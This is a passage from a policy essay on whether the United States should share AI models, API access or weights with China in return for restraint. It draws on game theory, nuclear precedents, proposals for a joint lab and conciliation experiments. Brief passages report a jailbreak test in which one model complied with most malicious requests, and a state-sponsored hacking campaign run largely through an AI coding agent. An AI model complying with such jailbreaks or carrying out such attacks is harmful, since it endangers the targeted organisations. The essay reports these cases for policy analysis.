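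In the second extension, the rival can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader has to hand over knowledge on a fixed schedule. Such a deal can collapse through bad luck. After a long run of failed research, the leader may have nothing new left to share, and the rival can't tell whether the leader is being honest about that.

These results come from numerical searches, so they show that deals without monitoring are possible for some values but give little evidence of how common those values are. Each extension also makes only one side uncertain about the other, whereas the United States and China would both have doubts.

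Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also finds that monitoring need not be very good. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development without sharing anything, and either may advance in secret. The illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for a race after the other side catches the cheating. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating stops paying when

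1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

which means that *p* must be at least about 32 per cent. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A cautious government would want much better odds.

Gan's model also gives a reason to worry about generous sharing. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring the follower then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leader has more reason to honour a deal with a stronger rival, but less time to respond if the rival breaks it.

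If both sides fear a catastrophe enough, the leader may not have to offer access to get restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that would both be ruined by a disaster. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, they can hold each other to a slower pace without either giving the other anything in return. Restraint is harder if each firm can hide its latest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

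### What each step leaves the rival able to do

Stafford and Trager have in mind the transfer of knowledge, such as technical designs, training for scientists and ways of operating a system safely. They mention that the leader could instead let the rival use the technology through an API without learning how it works, an option they group with cash payments. This comparison is relevant to staged sharing because API access is the first stage.

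If the rival stops frontier research in return for API access, its companies and hospitals may use an excellent model, but its researchers fall out of practice or leave for other work while the leader keeps learning how to build better systems. After a few years, the leader could switch off the service, and the rival would struggle to compete again. A rival that foresees this won't give up its own programme for an API. Access does help the rival's own research somewhat, since its engineers can use the model to write code and train their own models on its answers. But the more the rival uses the API to maintain its frontier programme, the less restraint the leader gets in return.

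Hosted deployment is only a little better for the rival, because the leader can still end access. But if the rival owns the machines, it may keep chips that it could use to train its own models, unless the leader has locked the chips to one purpose.

Weights preserve much more of the rival's threat than API access or hosted deployment, because the rival would still have a capable model to run, study and build on if the leader broke the deal. But weights contain no instructions for producing the next model. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects to treating knowledge as a quantity that one developer can hand to another, since knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for drawing conclusions from it. If so, training methods and experienced researchers might keep a rival in the race better than weights would, but the staged sequence includes neither.

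In the model, as with weights, the leader can never take back what it has shared, so its leverage over the rival comes from being able to withhold the next delivery. Transferring weights could work similarly if the leader regularly handed over newer ones. Stafford and Trager suggest a comparable rule, under which the leader would share all its research up to a certain date. If the leader hands over weights only once, the rival can take them and go on racing.

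The model also understates the risk of sharing weights. It assumes that knowledge the leader has already tested causes no further accidents when the rival uses it, but the leader's tests offer much less assurance once the rival has fine-tuned the weights.

The steps that are safest for the leader therefore do the least to make its promises believable. It is probably best for the leader to ask for less at first. In return for API access, the rival might give up one dangerous line of research and continue the rest. It would then still have a working programme if the leader cut off access. The leader could wait to ask for a general halt until it was ready to offer more durable access.

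Countries other than China face a milder version of this choice. Stanford REAP, a university research group, expects them to combine assured access to foreign models with AI capacity of their own, partly to deter others from cutting them off. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to support access to AI applications abroad, in part to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute". This is a reasonable way to win customers among friendly states, but Beijing would see the same offer as an attempt to make China dependent.

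### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

*Sharing the AI Windfall* counts sharing as power-sharing when it shifts the balance of power between giver and recipient. Money and monitored access to a model usually provide benefits without shifting power. Its examples of power-sharing are giving the recipient frontier model weights, offensive military technology, or a veto over important decisions about developing or deploying AI. API access therefore counts as sharing benefits, and transferring weights counts as sharing power. Hosted deployment also counts as sharing benefits as long as the leader keeps control of the weights. The distinction is blurry, though, because a large enough financial benefit also shifts power if the giver can't take it back.

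A rival might accept benefits in return for modest restraint, such as stricter safety testing. Stopping its own programme is a much larger sacrifice. If the United States asked this of China, Beijing would have to consider that Washington might later break its promise, leaving the United States in sole control of a powerful technology and China with little to show for its restraint. The essay notes that in a tense period China might even attack American data centres to prevent this.

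The Stafford–Trager deal ends in roughly the situation China would fear. Once the leader reaches transformative AI, it wins the prize, the rival suffers its loss, and the rival's threat to resume racing no longer gives it leverage. The rival in the model accepts this because it was unlikely to win anyway. A government that feared permanent domination would probably want protection that lasted after the leader reached transformative AI. Having the weights of the leader's most advanced system might provide that protection. A veto over how the leader used the system might also provide it, but only if the leader could not ignore the veto.

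Dennis and colleagues explain that credible promises to share power can make losing a race less damaging and so make racing less attractive. But power-sharing also poses a danger to the leader, and possibly to everyone else, because sharing technology can narrow the gap and draw in a rival that would otherwise have stayed out. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that if two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up. Helping such a state catch up could remove the main thing keeping it from using the technology.

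### The nuclear bargain

The main precedent for offering technology in exchange for abstention is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states without the weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In 1958, American intelligence had judged some of these objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade.

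The superpowers revised the text, and Article IV of the final treaty commits its members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections and accounting intended to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of their gap condition: the superpowers made concessions because several countries were close to a bomb, and most other countries signed because they were not too close to one and wanted help with nuclear power.

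The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. But Swango also reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies demanded something in return for joining, and the argument depends mostly on that point. It is harder to say how much the technology contributed to restraint. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them today, but many of the others had security guarantees from a nuclear ally.

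A more serious objection is that civilian aid helped spread the ability to make weapons. Stafford and Trager cite three studies, by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which found that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. States that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to get assistance, so the aid may not have caused the whole difference. Fuhrmann also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that some states joined to get civilian technology, because most major suppliers began to require membership of nonproliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Assistance seems safest when the supplier requires a nonproliferation commitment first.

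The IAEA went decades without a model agreement for inspecting undeclared nuclear activities. According to *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), it gained one only in 1997, after the discovery of clandestine weapons programmes earlier that decade.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. First, civilian reactors are separate from bombs, and inspectors can monitor the material that would have to be diverted from one to the other. A general AI model has no such dividing line, since the same system can help a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Narrow models are closer to civilian reactors. Second, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own nuclear weapons while asking weaker states, through the NPT, to forgo them. The treaty recognised China as one of five nuclear powers, but in AI the United States would be asking China, its main competitor, to accept the position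 of a have-not.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 came closer to a bargain between adversaries. Iran limited its nuclear programme and admitted inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) recounts that Iran complied at first, then began to reduce its compliance as American sanctions intensified. Iran had kept the ability to resume the restricted work, as the Stafford–Trager model recommends, and it used that ability. But the threat of resumption had not kept the United States to its side of the deal. A leader may think such a threat is small, or have domestic reasons for ignoring it.

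### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. Its title recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a coalition whose members make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, to share its benefits widely, and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Members could choose among benefits such as subsidised access to models, dedicated computing power to run them, help adapting them to local needs, and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models.

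Benefit-sharing compensates members of an agreement for what they give up by accepting regulation. But O'Keefe warns that it could backfire if a state left the agreement and took computing power and model weights with it. The benefits therefore have to be valuable to the recipient and safe for everyone else if the recipient leaves. API access easily meets the safety requirement, but weight transfer does not.

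This is nearly the opposite of the lesson from Stafford and Trager, whose deal depends on the rival being able to leave and compete. O'Keefe's design mainly guards against a dishonest recipient, but a rival has at least as much reason to guard against a dishonest leader. The design makes sense for a country with no frontier programme, which has no threat to give up and gains access it would otherwise lack. China would be giving up a programme that already works, and it is unlikely to do so for benefits it would lose on leaving the deal.

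O'Keefe doesn't rule out Chinese membership. The plan relies on the United States and its allies being able to deny others advanced chips. If China builds its own chip industry, O'Keefe expects the plan to be seriously weakened unless China is admitted. The coalition would then want China as a member because it could no longer shut China out, but it would also have lost much of what it could offer China for joining.

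## The cases for sharing nothing and for sharing everything at once

O'Keefe would bring China into a coalition mainly because shutting it out might stop working. Anthropic and several American policy writers think that shutting China out works and that the United States should do more of it. At the other extreme, the academics Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib would have the two countries share their best AI from the start. Neither position allows for a sequence in which the rival earns each step.

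### Widening the lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition with China could stand in 2028. In the good version, the United States and its allies have tightened their controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the bad version, they have left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. When it wrote the paper, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead.

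The forecast depends on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close anyway because they have talented researchers, smuggle chips or rent access to chips in foreign data centres, and distil American models.

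In the bad scenario, Chinese laboratories close the gap partly because they can still use American models in their own AI research. API access, the mildest step in staged sharing, would make that easier. Anthropic asks policymakers to restrict such access further and warns that the American advantage "will be lost if it is given directly to our competitors".

China's commerce ministry disputes part of this account. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models, while describing distillation as common practice in both countries. If Chinese companies did catch up mostly by their own efforts, withholding access would slow them less than Anthropic expects, and granting it would also help them less.

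Anthropic's main worry is what the Chinese Communist Party would do with better AI. It says China's army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government can deploy a new capability within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had patched the flaws.

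This is a strong objection to handing over weights, because the giver then cannot control who uses them. Under API access, the provider can at least refuse requests that it recognises as military. It won't recognise all of them, since a request to speed up scheduling software looks much the same whether the customer is an airline or an air force.

### A lead as a safety margin

Anthropic also argues that a comfortable American lead makes AI development safer. If Chinese models match American ones, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also says that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals,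 DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

A lead gives a country time for caution, but the country has to use it that way. In Anthropic's good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that the United States isn't using it to work more slowly and carefully. A lead over China also wouldn't relieve the pressure that American companies put on one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique that describes the stronger versions of the US–China race as largely a fiction and the actual race as one among companies based mostly in the United States.

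Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that trying to stay ahead is dangerous. The United States might be overtaken. A country that expects to fall permanently behind might start a war, and even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Both countries might also cut corners and lose control of the AI. They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so an American effort to pull away could start that race.

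### Bargaining power

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead, since Beijing would then have more reason to make concessions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, recommends a similar mix of narrow safety talks and heavy pressure in a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He points out that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis, and that China's leaders have had no comparable scare. On this view, a government that offers its models early gives up leverage before the other side is ready to make concessions in return.

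But the Cold War can also support the opposite conclusion. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that there will be no credible conversation on governing such AI until Beijing has comparable capabilities, as the Soviet Union eventually did with nuclear weapons. A much weaker state may see any agreement as a way of keeping it weak. Leverage is then most useful for winning small concessions, such as better conduct in cyberspace, and least useful for getting the rival to halt its own programme.

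### Cheating

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, go further than Anthropic. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they oppose any agreement to limit AI. They are writing about treaties, but their objections also apply to offering models in return for restraint, which is a form of arms control.

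They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce an agreement against American companies, whereas the Communist Party would decide how far Chinese companies had to comply. They add that China would gain from a mutual slowdown because it is behind. Inspection would also be difficult, because an inspector counting equipment could not tell whether a model was being used to draft legal briefs or phishing campaigns. They read Atoms for Peace, which O'Keefe uses as a model, as a programme that spread weapons expertise under cover of civilian aid.

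Their main historical example is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German rearmament after the First World War. By their own account, the other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped. Enforcing limits on API access takes much less political will, because the leading state can respond to a violation by ending a service, without rearming or risking a war. However, a company with a large Chinese business might lobby against ending the service, which could lead to hesitation like that of the 1930s.

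Dodge and Hochberg also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and broke into roughly four. This is good evidence that monitoring does not prevent misuse. But Anthropic did not officially serve users in China at the time, so refusing to sell there had not prevented it either. Anthropic discovered the campaign because the model was running on servers it controlled. It could not have done so this way if the group had been running its own copy of the weights.

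They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, cloud services, software and skilled people while they still dominate the supply, perhaps for another five to ten years. They concede that enforcement is poor. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese customers reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had nominally closed the region to them. If China can evade export controls as well as treaties, the risk of cheating is an argument against both. One advantage of denial is that the United States has given nothing away when it discovers the evasion.

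### Talks without models

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes a milder case for refusal. It would leave access to American models off the agenda. Officials and technical experts from both countries would instead compare methods for testing models and reducing a short list of dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons development. Each country would adopt whatever precautions it thought sensible, regardless of what the other did.

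They accept that Chinese institutions might benefit from the latest American models for cyber defence, and they don't claim that access would be especially dangerous. But they consider the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington, a phrase they take from the industry analyst Paul Triolo, and they note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos. They also rule out trades on principle, such as more powerful chips in return for limits on open-source models. An exchange among engineers can survive a bad year in diplomacy more easily if neither side is tracking what the other owes.

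Their position is compatible with a gradual approach. They expect the two governments might one day discuss red lines and limits on releases, after slowly building confidence. Someone who favours staged sharing could accept all of this as a preliminary stage, and Freeman's ranking of easy and hard gestures also fits a gradual approach. The two sides disagree over whether models should ever become the reward. Political toxicity is a good reason not to propose sharing models this year, but it is little evidence of whether the policy would work.

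### Who gains from refusal

Anthropic has a commercial stake in the policies it recommends. It makes money by selling access to models whose weights it keeps secret, and it asks the government to limit its Chinese competitors' access to chips, stop them from training their models on its models' answers, and promote American AI abroad. In the scenario it considers good, Chinese companies win customers only in a narrow group of autocracies.

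American companies are already losing business to that competition. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open models match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. Companies that rely too heavily on selling access could see their margins shrink. According to the critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, talk of a race is used to justify policies that favour AI companies over the rest of society.

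Refusal also costs Anthropic sales. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that the company, which already excluded customers in China, extended the ban in September 2025 to Chinese-owned subsidiaries and organisations overseas. The extension may have protected more valuable sales than it gave up, by making distillation harder. Anthropic can be right despite its commercial interest, and its figures on chips and safety tests don't depend on its motives. Its claim that distillation accounts for much of China's progress deserves more caution, because Anthropic itself holds most of the evidence.

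According to a note, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the middle section of Dodge and Hochberg's article, using ideas and a structure that came out of a conversation between the model and one of the authors, who then edited the text. That section contains the argument for strict export controls, which Anthropic also supports.

### The reply on behalf of small steps

Opponents of any sharing object that a staged offer does harm from the first step, because the rival learns from the model immediately, while the restraint it promised in return may never come. Supporters of staging have to reply that the leader can make the first step small enough that this harm matters little.

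*Before parity* contains a proposal of about that size. The United States would offer a negotiated list of important Chinese firms a chance to have Mythos check their software for vulnerabilities, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and a cap would limit how much text the model processed. The firms would get a list of flaws to fix without using the model themselves, so they could hardly distil it. The difficulty is that Beijing would have to let American engineers search the code of its most important companies for weaknesses, which any security ministry would be reluctant to approve.

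Refusing to share also doesn't block access completely. Chinese developers already reach American models through proxies, and The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that more of them are doing so because the American models are better at writing code. With an official channel, the provider would at least know who its customers were. But the channel probably wouldn't replace the grey market, because anyone with something to hide would keep using a proxy.

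None of this answers the objection to sharing weights. A leading state that accepted Anthropic's premises might still offer an old, narrow model over an API, where the possible loss is small, but it would have no reason to promise that it will eventually transfer weights.

### Why Beijing might say no

There are several reasons to doubt that China would accept whatever the United States offered, although the debate in Washington tends to assume it would.

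In June 2026, Washington showed how quickly it could cut off API customers, and America's friends were among the first affected. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying of the lesson, "It is never a good idea to have one option." A rival has even more reason to worry. Days before the cut-off, a commentary on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (2026), noted that even British banks needed approval from Anthropic and the American government to use Mythos. It called this control a new form of hegemony, cheaper to run than military hegemony, and urged China to hold on to its own AI, while admitting that China had no public equivalent of Mythos.

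*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for dependent states in general. It advises them to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, in case a supplier withdraws its service. The machines are a real constraint, since the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 recommends groups of 64 or more specialised chips. A state that followed this advice would want weights most and API access least, but the leader would offer API access first and weights last. The recipient would therefore have the least reason to give anything in return for the first step.

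Surveillance is another reason for the rival to decline API access. eWeek's *China's Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that Anthropic rejects the Chinese regulator's charge of a backdoor in Claude Code and says the code was there to detect prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy the model. Both descriptions could fit the same code. The leader can tolerate API access because it can monitor use, but that same monitoring may make the offer unacceptable to the rival.

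China's policy of self-reliance may also lead it to refuse an offer of models. The closest precedent is the American decision in 2025 to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chips to China. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* observes that the plan to keep China dependent on American technology clashed with Beijing's push for independence from it. By December, Washington had agreed to sell newer chips, and The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) said that China did not want them. Anthropic, by contrast, says that executives at Chinese AI companies complain of a desperate shortage of chips, and that it is mostly officials and state media who call the export controls futile. Chinese companies and their government may want different things, in which case an offer of models could be popular with Chinese engineers and still fail.

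China may also feel that it is close enough to the United States in AI to manage alone. Euronews (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, before Mythos. In July, Beijing launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, where it can promote cooperation on terms it has helped to write.

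Some evidence suggests that Beijing might accept access. In August, The Next Web relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials feared Mythos as a weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. The think tank that approached Amodei evidently thought access was worth asking for. Beijing would probably turn down a general service running last year's model, but it might hesitate longer before refusing a defensive tool that it could not yet build.

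### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to call the race off. They conclude that the closer the United States and China are in AI, the more each should prefer cooperation, provided both dislike the risk of ruin more than they like the prospect of dominance.

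This seems to contradict Stafford and Trager, in whose model a close rival races and a more distant one accepts a deal. But their deal leaves the leader to win in the end, which a close rival has no reason to accept, while Goldstein and Salib would have both countries reach transformative AI together. Anthropic could use Goldstein and Salib's footrace to reply that a country able to lengthen its lead to nine and a half miles would have less need to cooperate. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a lead of that size is attainable.

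A second essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), proposes sharing as the remedy. It rejects disarmament because giving up missiles saves a country money, whereas giving up advanced AI also means giving up medicines and economic growth. Unlike a missile, an existing AI model can be copied for almost nothing, and the original owner keeps it after giving a copy away. If the leader hands over a copy, the rival catches up at once. If both countries always did this, neither could gain a decisive advantage from having the better model, and neither would need to fear defeat.

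They call it naive to rely on a bare promise to share. A country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one, and the recipient would have nothing to compare it with. Both the rival and the leader would therefore keep racing as insurance. Checking which model a provider is actually serving is a related problem at every step of a staged offer.

Their answer is to build the best model in a joint laboratory, which would combine two leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. An American and a Chinese chief executive might run it together, with equal control for the two governments, which would direct their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and fine-tune it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the chips used for inference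 roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

This last condition involves chips, which can't be copied for free as weights can, and a chip in China is one that the United States can't use. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If inference chips were divided in that ratio, an equal split would require the United States to give up 5 of every 11 it has. No step in the staged sequence requires anything comparable.

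The argument also assumes that the winner of the race could dominate the loser. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this and thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, coming second is much less dangerous, and a country might reasonably decide that avoiding it doesn't justify sharing its laboratories and chips.

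### Where the secret goes

When two countries build a model together in a joint laboratory, neither has to wonder whether the other has handed over its best model, but each still has to wonder whether the other has a better laboratory somewhere else. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that each country would worry about the other racing in secret. They argue that the most powerful systems will need industrial facilities too large to hide, and that the two countries need transparency only about the very best models.

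The point about size has some force, because a government can look for buildings, power lines and chip deliveries, which are easier to find than a file. Chinese and American researchers working together would also know what the state of the art required, and might notice if talented colleagues began leaving for unnamed employers. So the laboratory does make a very hard question somewhat easier to answer.

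The second half of the reply is less convincing. Goldstein and Salib say that other laboratories would matter less once both countries were confident that OpenSeek led the world, but the countries could gain that confidence only by learning how good the other laboratories' models were. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave out Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot, all of which have unreleased models.

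The laboratory might even create new ways to hide an advantage. Each country would have a copy of the world's best model and could keep training it at home. Fine-tuning needs far fewer chips than training from scratch, so either country could secretly improve the model in an ordinary data centre. It could do much of this work on the chips it received for inference. Goldstein and Salib could answer that such improvements would be small compared with the next joint model, and they may be right. But their argument from size applies only to a rival that trains from scratch, which a country with a copy of OpenSeek's model would not need to do.

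Sharing a workplace brings risks as well. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judges joint research by how far it could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. Work on a frontier model would pose a high risk on all three counts. Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the two countries as an advantage, which is fair for ideas about AI but not for other information a visiting intelligence officer might obtain. Belfield, who would keep adversaries out of a joint project, suggests remote cryptographic monitoring as one way to manage tensions with them.

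### One leap or several

Goldstein and Salib do not discuss a staged sequence, but their reasoning counts against one. At every step before the last, the rival remains behind and has as much reason as ever to fear losing. Goldstein and Salib point out that if AI speeds up its own development, each increase in a country's lead may be worth more than the one before. A lag of a few months, which looks like a harmless safety margin in a staged offer, could then be decisive. A rival that expected this might attack before the final step. A staged offer also has the weakness of the bare promise, because the leader could be holding back something better.

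People who favour sharing in stages can accept most of this and still doubt that sharing everything at once is possible. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic when trust is so low, and recommends technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate after an AI incident. None of Xiao's examples involves sharing a model. Elon Musk called for cooperation between American and Chinese laboratories in September 2026, but experts thought a sweeping deal was unlikely at the following week's summit (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*).

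The laboratory would also have to be built in stages. It would not start with the best model in the world, and neither government would want to move its best researchers and chips there before the other did. They could begin with a small project and enlarge it. But a laboratory without the most advanced models would not reassure either country about the other's most advanced work, so the two would eventually have to commit their main programmes together. Like a transfer of weights, that commitment is hard to split into stages or reverse, since researchers can't unlearn what they have seen.

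By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib were taking a harder line. Their paper *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten throttling to bring about a mutual slowdown. The American government had not settled on refusal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and calls a middle path more likely than either.

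## Whether small conciliatory steps have worked before

Psychologists have tested Osgood's strategy in the laboratory since the 1960s. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also took about ten steps of roughly the kind he recommended. The other side responded to some within days but left others unanswered for years.

### Laboratory tests

The standard experiment uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in Axelrod's tournaments. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Subjects believe they are playing another person, but the experimenter has scripted the opponent's moves to compare strategies.

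Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test of Osgood's proposal, known as GRIT, in 1968. Ten years later, Lindskold and Collins had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against one of four scripts. The GRIT script began with a general statement of intent, announced its choices beforehand, and retaliated to some extent when the subject exploited it. A second script made deceptive announcements, a third played tit-for-tat in silence, and the fourth cooperated half the time. GRIT drew the most cooperation, and it worked as well on groups as on individuals. That is mildly encouraging for diplomacy, because governments are groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals.

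In the last ten rounds, all four scripts cooperated every time and announced nothing, and GRIT's advantage disappeared towards the end. By then, consistent cooperation worked as well as GRIT, even when the opponent had lied throughout the earlier rounds.

The comparison with tit-for-tat was not quite fair, since only one of the two strategies included communication. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) tested the effects of strategy and communication separately. Eighty subjects played a version of the game with six choices in each round, which Betz described to them as an arms race. Their opponent followed either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and either communicated or stayed silent. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication drew the most. A later experiment with 120 subjects found no gain from adding tit-for-tat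 to GRIT.

A state that offers access to a model has to move first, and its rival can take the benefit without reciprocating. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested this situation with 96 subjects, who chose before, after or at the same time as a scripted player. Those who chose second could most easily exploit a cooperative opponent. GRIT still drew more cooperation than the control script in all three orders, and this time the advantage lasted through the final rounds, when the script no longer retaliated. The control was a weak comparison, though, because it cooperated only half the time, which gave subjects little reason to trust it.

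The wording of an offer matters too. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, Lindskold and Finch (1981) had 48 subjects play ten rounds and then gave some of them a handwritten note. In one version, the sender offered to cooperate if the subject did. In the other, the sender said they would cooperate because that would earn both players the most points. Both notes drew more cooperation than no note, and the unconditional one drew the most, particularly in the last ten rounds, when the sender always cooperated. A staged offer of AI, with conditions attached to each new step, is much more like the conditional note.

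Giving a rival access to a model also resembles economic aid more than a move in a game. In *Reaching for ripeness*, Barkat (2018) tested two conciliatory gestures, economic aid and an apology, on people in simulated intractable conflicts over either resources or identity. Both gestures made people more willing to negotiate in the identity conflict. In the resource conflict, aid did no better than an apology, and only the apology increased empathy. The contest over AI involves both resources and identity, but to the extent that it is about chips and markets, model access may change fewer minds than the state sharing it expects.

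None of these experiments captures what makes sharing AI risky. The stakes in the games are the same in every round, so even the worst mistake loses a player only a few points. The points a subject wins by exploiting the opponent don't help in later rounds, whereas a rival that exploits access to a model may build a better one of its own. The subjects are usually students, who don't have to satisfy generals or voters. The scripted player keeps making friendly gestures because it follows the experimenter's script, but a president who did the same might lose an election.

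Studies of real governments partly make up for this. Patchen's *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (1987) reviewed both kinds of research and found in each that a strategy of usually returning like for like works, provided that one side is willing to make a unilateral gesture when the two get stuck in mutual hostility.

### Kennedy and the test ban

The most famous conciliatory gesture was President Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963. He called for a relaxation of tensions and said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. Less than ten days later, according to Russia Matters, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. Within a month and a half, they had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed tests only underground. In the following months, each side announced cuts in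 its military budget and in its production of material for bombs. Bunn and Holloway add that the Soviet Union withdrew some 20,000 troops from East Germany and the United States withdrew 14,000 from West Germany.

It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Matthew Bunn writes in an article for the Belfer Center that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood, who reads the episode as GRIT, found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, including a copy that a man in Michigan had sent to the White House, but the listing doesn't show whether Kennedy read it. Bunn and Holloway think that the speech's language was close to GRIT but that its one concrete measure was conditional, since Kennedy would stop nuclear testing in the atmosphere only while the Soviet Union did the same.

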